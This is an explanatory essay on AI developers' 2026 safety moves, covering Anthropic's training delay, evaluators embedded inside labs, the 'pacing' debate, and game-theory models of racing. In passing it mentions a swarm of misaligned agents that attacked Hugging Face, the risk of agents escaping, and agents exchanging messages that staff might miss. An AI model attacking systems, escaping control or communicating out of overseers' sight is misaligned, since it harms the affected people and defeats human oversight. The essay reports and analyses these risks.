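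Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had decided to release Fable 5, so its suspension was not voluntary restraint like the company's decision to restrict Mythos.

OpenAI has also shown some restraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But by the end of August it was training a model well beyond any it had released. It later shelved a launch because the model failed safety tests, which is better evidence of restraint because safety tests are meant to stop such launches.

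Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further at the end of November and paused the general release of all new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Holding back a release protects people from misuse by customers, but it protects them much less from loss of control, because the company can go on using the model itself.

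### Evaluators inside the companies

Almost all of the specialists surveyed in 2023 wanted outside audits. In September 2026 Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to having evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic kept this specific promise within weeks, and by November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the work had begun.

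Anthropic gave the details in an October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have the new access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

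Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the evaluators' position sound stronger than it is. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their regulator can order the bank to change. By contrast, METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run.

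How much the public learns will depend on the redactions. "Narrow" redactions should leave more public than Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment did. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, may also make employees there hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

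When critics and defenders argue about such announcements, they tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the company responded at all, whether it did what it had promised, and whether that was enough.

Anthropic responded by delaying the release of its next model by six weeks, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It also reassigned staff, which could easily matter more than the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

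Outsiders can't yet confirm all of this. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished training one model and be calling the usual gap before the next one a pause. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators are better placed to check, if they are allowed to say what they find. The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

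Amodei described the delay as a new decision to meet a higher standard, not as something the company's policy required. This counts in Anthropic's favor, because it did more than it had committed to do, but it also shows how little the current policy commits it to do. In general, the records can show whether a company kept a promise only when the promise included a number, a date or a definite action. They show that Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline and that Anthropic let in its evaluators. They can't show whether Anthropic is keeping to Amodei's statement that it would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, because that depends on what the company believes.

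Whether the delay is enough depends on its purpose. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modeled how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low.

A six-week delay to one training run can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues. Its staff can spend November and December finding better methods and use them in the run that starts in January. The resulting model will arrive later than planned but may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

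For an experimental period, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives estimates for both waits, assuming they apply throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
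|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and one of its makers, Lifland, thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is far longer than any of the delays in the table.

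Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment, so the delay could succeed even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile. Amodei did invite readers to judge the delay by its effect on the race when he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's place in the race, but a company can lose ground to its rivals without slowing the field much.

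In January, outside experts could at least test the security improvements by trying to break in. Alignment is harder to check because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned well enough to train its successor. Until they have one, Anthropic will have to decide for itself when its delay has achieved its purpose.

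## Why developers who accept the warnings continue

Leaders of frontier AI developers often describe the danger much as their critics do. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building AI too fast is "reckless". He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Yet in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

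### The reasons they give

Amodei's first reason is that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the benefits are that large, a delay would also lead to deaths. This is a real reason to build AI, but a weaker reason to build it quickly, since a cure that arrives two years late would still help everyone who falls ill afterwards.

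He also argues that if careful companies stopped, others would carry on, and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A company at the frontier, he says, can at least influence the rest. In the November essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

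Amodei admits that this influence is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices fall far short of what is needed. Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

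He also argues that safety researchers need strong models to study. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

A company could use this argument forever to justify building stronger models, because researchers will always be able to learn something new from the next one. But Amodei now uses it to support slowing down, since safety researchers have less need of a stronger model if they can spend years learning from current ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

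Finally, Amodei says one company cannot slow the field. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei writes that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. He wants a US antitrust waiver, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

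Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that shifting attention to safety would have downsides, but that maintaining confidence in US companies justified them. On November 30 he went further and asked for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. The same day, OpenAI wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, medical treatments and national security. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical to hear such concern from Altman, who is so well placed to act on it.

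The two positions are compatible if Altman means that OpenAI should keep going until a limit applies to everyone. It would still be unclear why a company that wants a limit would not follow one on its own.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical answer. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

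A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe, working AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when µ is 2, which means the possible gap in skill between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

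| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

The danger grows down the first column because teams that know more can better judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team with no information about capabilities sees only a modest chance that dropping one precaution will decide the race, and dropping it makes disaster more likely if the team wins. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the trailing team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, because it considers defeat as bad as disaster. The leader can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

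More rivals usually raise the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about winning with an unsafe system. But more rivals can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

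The finding about knowledge seems to count against the evaluators that Amodei wants inside every company, since their reports could make a company hurry by showing that a rival is close behind. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements. Companies that want to slow down together have to check that the others are doing so, and proof that a rival is keeping its promise may allow a company to relax. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy gets in the way of trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites newer work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that two firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

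The model contains no measurements, and it assumes a single finish line. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and can lose one round without losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about behavior. In its experiment, players who fell behind made less safe choices, but this result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, and the race was short and highly simplified.

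### Two companies and a choice

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a company might race even if it would rather not. Two companies each choose to be careful or to race. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. Racing earns more whatever the rival does, so both race and earn 1 when they could have earned 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes real developers in roughly this position, with all of them spending less on safety than they would like while their places in the race hardly change.

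Now suppose a catastrophe would cost each company 100. Its probability is zero if both are careful, 10 percent if one races and 10.5 percent if both race. The table gives the first company's average result.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Company races | 4 − 10 = −6 | 1 − 10.5 = −9.5 |

If the rival is careful, the company does better by being careful too (3 against −6). If the rival races, it does better by racing (−9.5 against −10). Both companies fully understand the danger and would much prefer that neither raced. But each will race if it is sure the other will, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to be careful.

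In this example, being unsure that rivals will slow down is a poor excuse for racing, because care requires very little trust. Care is the better choice whenever a company thinks its rival has more than a 1 in 19 chance (about 5 percent) of being careful. A company that is careful while its rival races loses only half a point compared with racing, but one that races while its rival is careful loses nine points compared with being careful.

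### What the answer depends on

Other numbers are more favorable to the companies. If falling behind also drove away investors and staff, the careful company's payoff before accounting for catastrophe might be −5 instead of 0, and it would need to be about 38 percent confident in its rival. Russell's claim that investors would replace a chief executive who slowed down alone, if correct, supports using a payoff below 0.

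With more rivals, a company also needs more confidence in each one before it does better by being careful. Suppose there are five companies, each decides independently, and a single racer is enough to create the 10 percent risk. A company would then need to believe that each rival has nearly a one-half chance of being careful. If it is certain that even one rival will race, whether in California or in China, it does better by racing too.

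That last result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds almost no danger. In the example it adds half a percentage point, which loses a company 0.5 on average, while racing gains it 1. If it added more than one point, each company would do better to be careful even against a rival that was certain to race. This is probably the most important assumption, and nobody has measured how much danger a second racer really adds. Each extra developer means another set of agents that could escape and another team under pressure to skip a test, so it is hard to believe that the added risk is always tiny.

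The companies also have to agree that racing is dangerous. If a company puts the risk from racing alone below 1 percent and thinks a second racer would add little risk, it will race even if its rival is careful. A worried company cannot safely rely on a rival that thinks this way, even an honest one.

Whether companies choose care also depends on who would suffer from a catastrophe. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the main risk falls only on the careless player. If that were true for the two companies in the example, each would choose care whatever the other did. Restraint looks pointless only because a catastrophe would hit careful and careless companies alike.

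The 100 in the example counts only each company's own loss. If a company counted a loss of more than 200, it would be careful whatever its rival did. The public's loss in a real catastrophe would be far greater than any company's, so a choice that is rational for a developer can be terrible for the world. Gan's model includes a narrower version of this problem, which he calls the "hazard externality". Each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and its rivals bear the rest. His model also leaves out the public's losses.

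### How much one company can do alone

Some insiders think the companies exaggerate how hard it is to slow down unless their competitors do too. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem". The Jerusalem Post reported that he advised anyone doing something very dangerous to "just slow down".

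The models partly support his view. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the further ahead the leader is, the more safety it can choose without losing the race, and with a big enough lead it can choose complete safety. Developers can also change their minds. A company that slows down and sees its rivals speed up can speed up again, having lost some weeks. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is a small trial of this kind.

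Gan's calculations suggest that such trials help, though much less than a rule for every company. In his model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research accumulates over time. Racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to suit their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls by less than it would under the common rule.

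Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The results therefore show how much a common rule could achieve if the scenario were right and extra time reliably produced safety knowledge, but they are not evidence that companies really are racing this hard. Gan also finds that requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety while still racing would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent.

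Amodei sees this as an argument for legislation, but his critics say a company should still do its own part in the meantime, particularly if its leaders believe the danger is months away.

In his October letter, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Amodei's account of hiring suggests that this could work. If recruits can change a company's practices by explaining why they turned it down, researchers whose skills are scarce should be able to do the same by explaining why they quit.

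A researcher who leaves can no longer object to a launch or notice that agents are exchanging messages, and the replacement may worry less about the risks. If many people left together and gave the same reason, they would put more pressure on the company, but it would also lose more of the staff who might have caught a problem. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, and the answer could easily depend on whether managers act on a researcher's warnings or ignore them.

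### Whether a slowdown would serve the leading companies

A more suspicious reading of these essays is that the leading companies want to slow down because they would profit from it. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation in September 2026, describes how they would profit.

- A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on artificial superintelligence.
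- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.
- The companies could turn from costly research to earning back what they have already spent.
- If progress was about to level off anyway, a safety pause would be a convenient public explanation.

The evidence counts against the last of these. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Landymore writes that AI had by then solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The others are more plausible. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He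 adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering.

The request for an antitrust waiver has attracted particular distrust. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes a different way to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who agree to develop more slowly could also save money and charge more. A waiver that covered only safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with a regulator present at the talks, would carry less of that risk than a general permission to cooperate.

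The charge is easier to test now that Amodei has outlined the legislation he wants. He would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. Lifland quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block commercial releases and training inside a company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stronger laws than Congress in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

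A company that only wanted to avoid strict laws would be unlikely to ask for these. Some would hurt Anthropic more than its weaker competitors, since a waiting period matters most to the company with the best models. But his support for tighter limits on chip exports fits the charge as well as it fits his stated fear of authoritarian AI. Since either motive could lead to the same policy, asking whether the rules would make people safer is more useful than guessing why he wants them.

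### Objections from Washington and Beijing

If only governments can slow every developer down, the plan depends on governments that have so far been unwilling to do so. Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). His main argument was that slowing down would let China catch up.

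The Chinese government objected for a different reason. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Collins, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Amodei was asking Beijing to cooperate while also wanting to restrict its supply of chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, restricting chips reduces a rival's capability but may increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous.

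The industry was also divided. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days before it (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, suspected that the call was never meant to succeed (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*). A proposal that needs the consent of two hostile governments is indeed easy to make, but his suspicion was easier to hold in September than in November, when Anthropic imposed some restrictions on itself without waiting for either government.

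Governments have taken small steps. On September 29, six AI and chip companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. It could build some trust, but it would not let either country verify how fast the other is moving.

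The argument about China is the hardest part of the companies' defense to dismiss, because no American law can bind a Chinese developer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. If neither country could control such an AI, neither would win the race.

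Officials may not reason that way under pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. He expects that making the risk very small would take far longer than America's lead will last, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first to show that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed. This plan risks part of the American lead in the hope that China will respond, while Amodei's plan keeps the lead but may leave too little time to reduce the danger. Which plan is better depends on how willing China is to make a deal, and neither of them can know that without trying.

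### The leaders' warnings in court

The nonprofits that sued five developers in San Francisco in November 2026 cite the leaders' own warnings and ask a judge to stop all five together. Perhaps by design, their request avoids the companies' usual defense that it would be pointless for one to stop alone. An order against all five would come close to the common rule for American companies that Amodei says he wants, although it would be far stricter than anything he has proposed.

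The companies still have good arguments. An order from a California court would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it would delay whatever medical benefits AI brings. A judge may also think that Congress should make a decision this large. A chief executive who says that AI could destroy civilization has admitted knowing about a danger, but not that the company's precautions are unfair or unlawful.

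Whatever the judge decides, lawyers will now have a reason to tell executives to say less about the danger. If executives followed that advice, the public would lose a major source of information about developers' fears. Investor disclosure rules, however, give companies a reason to say more.
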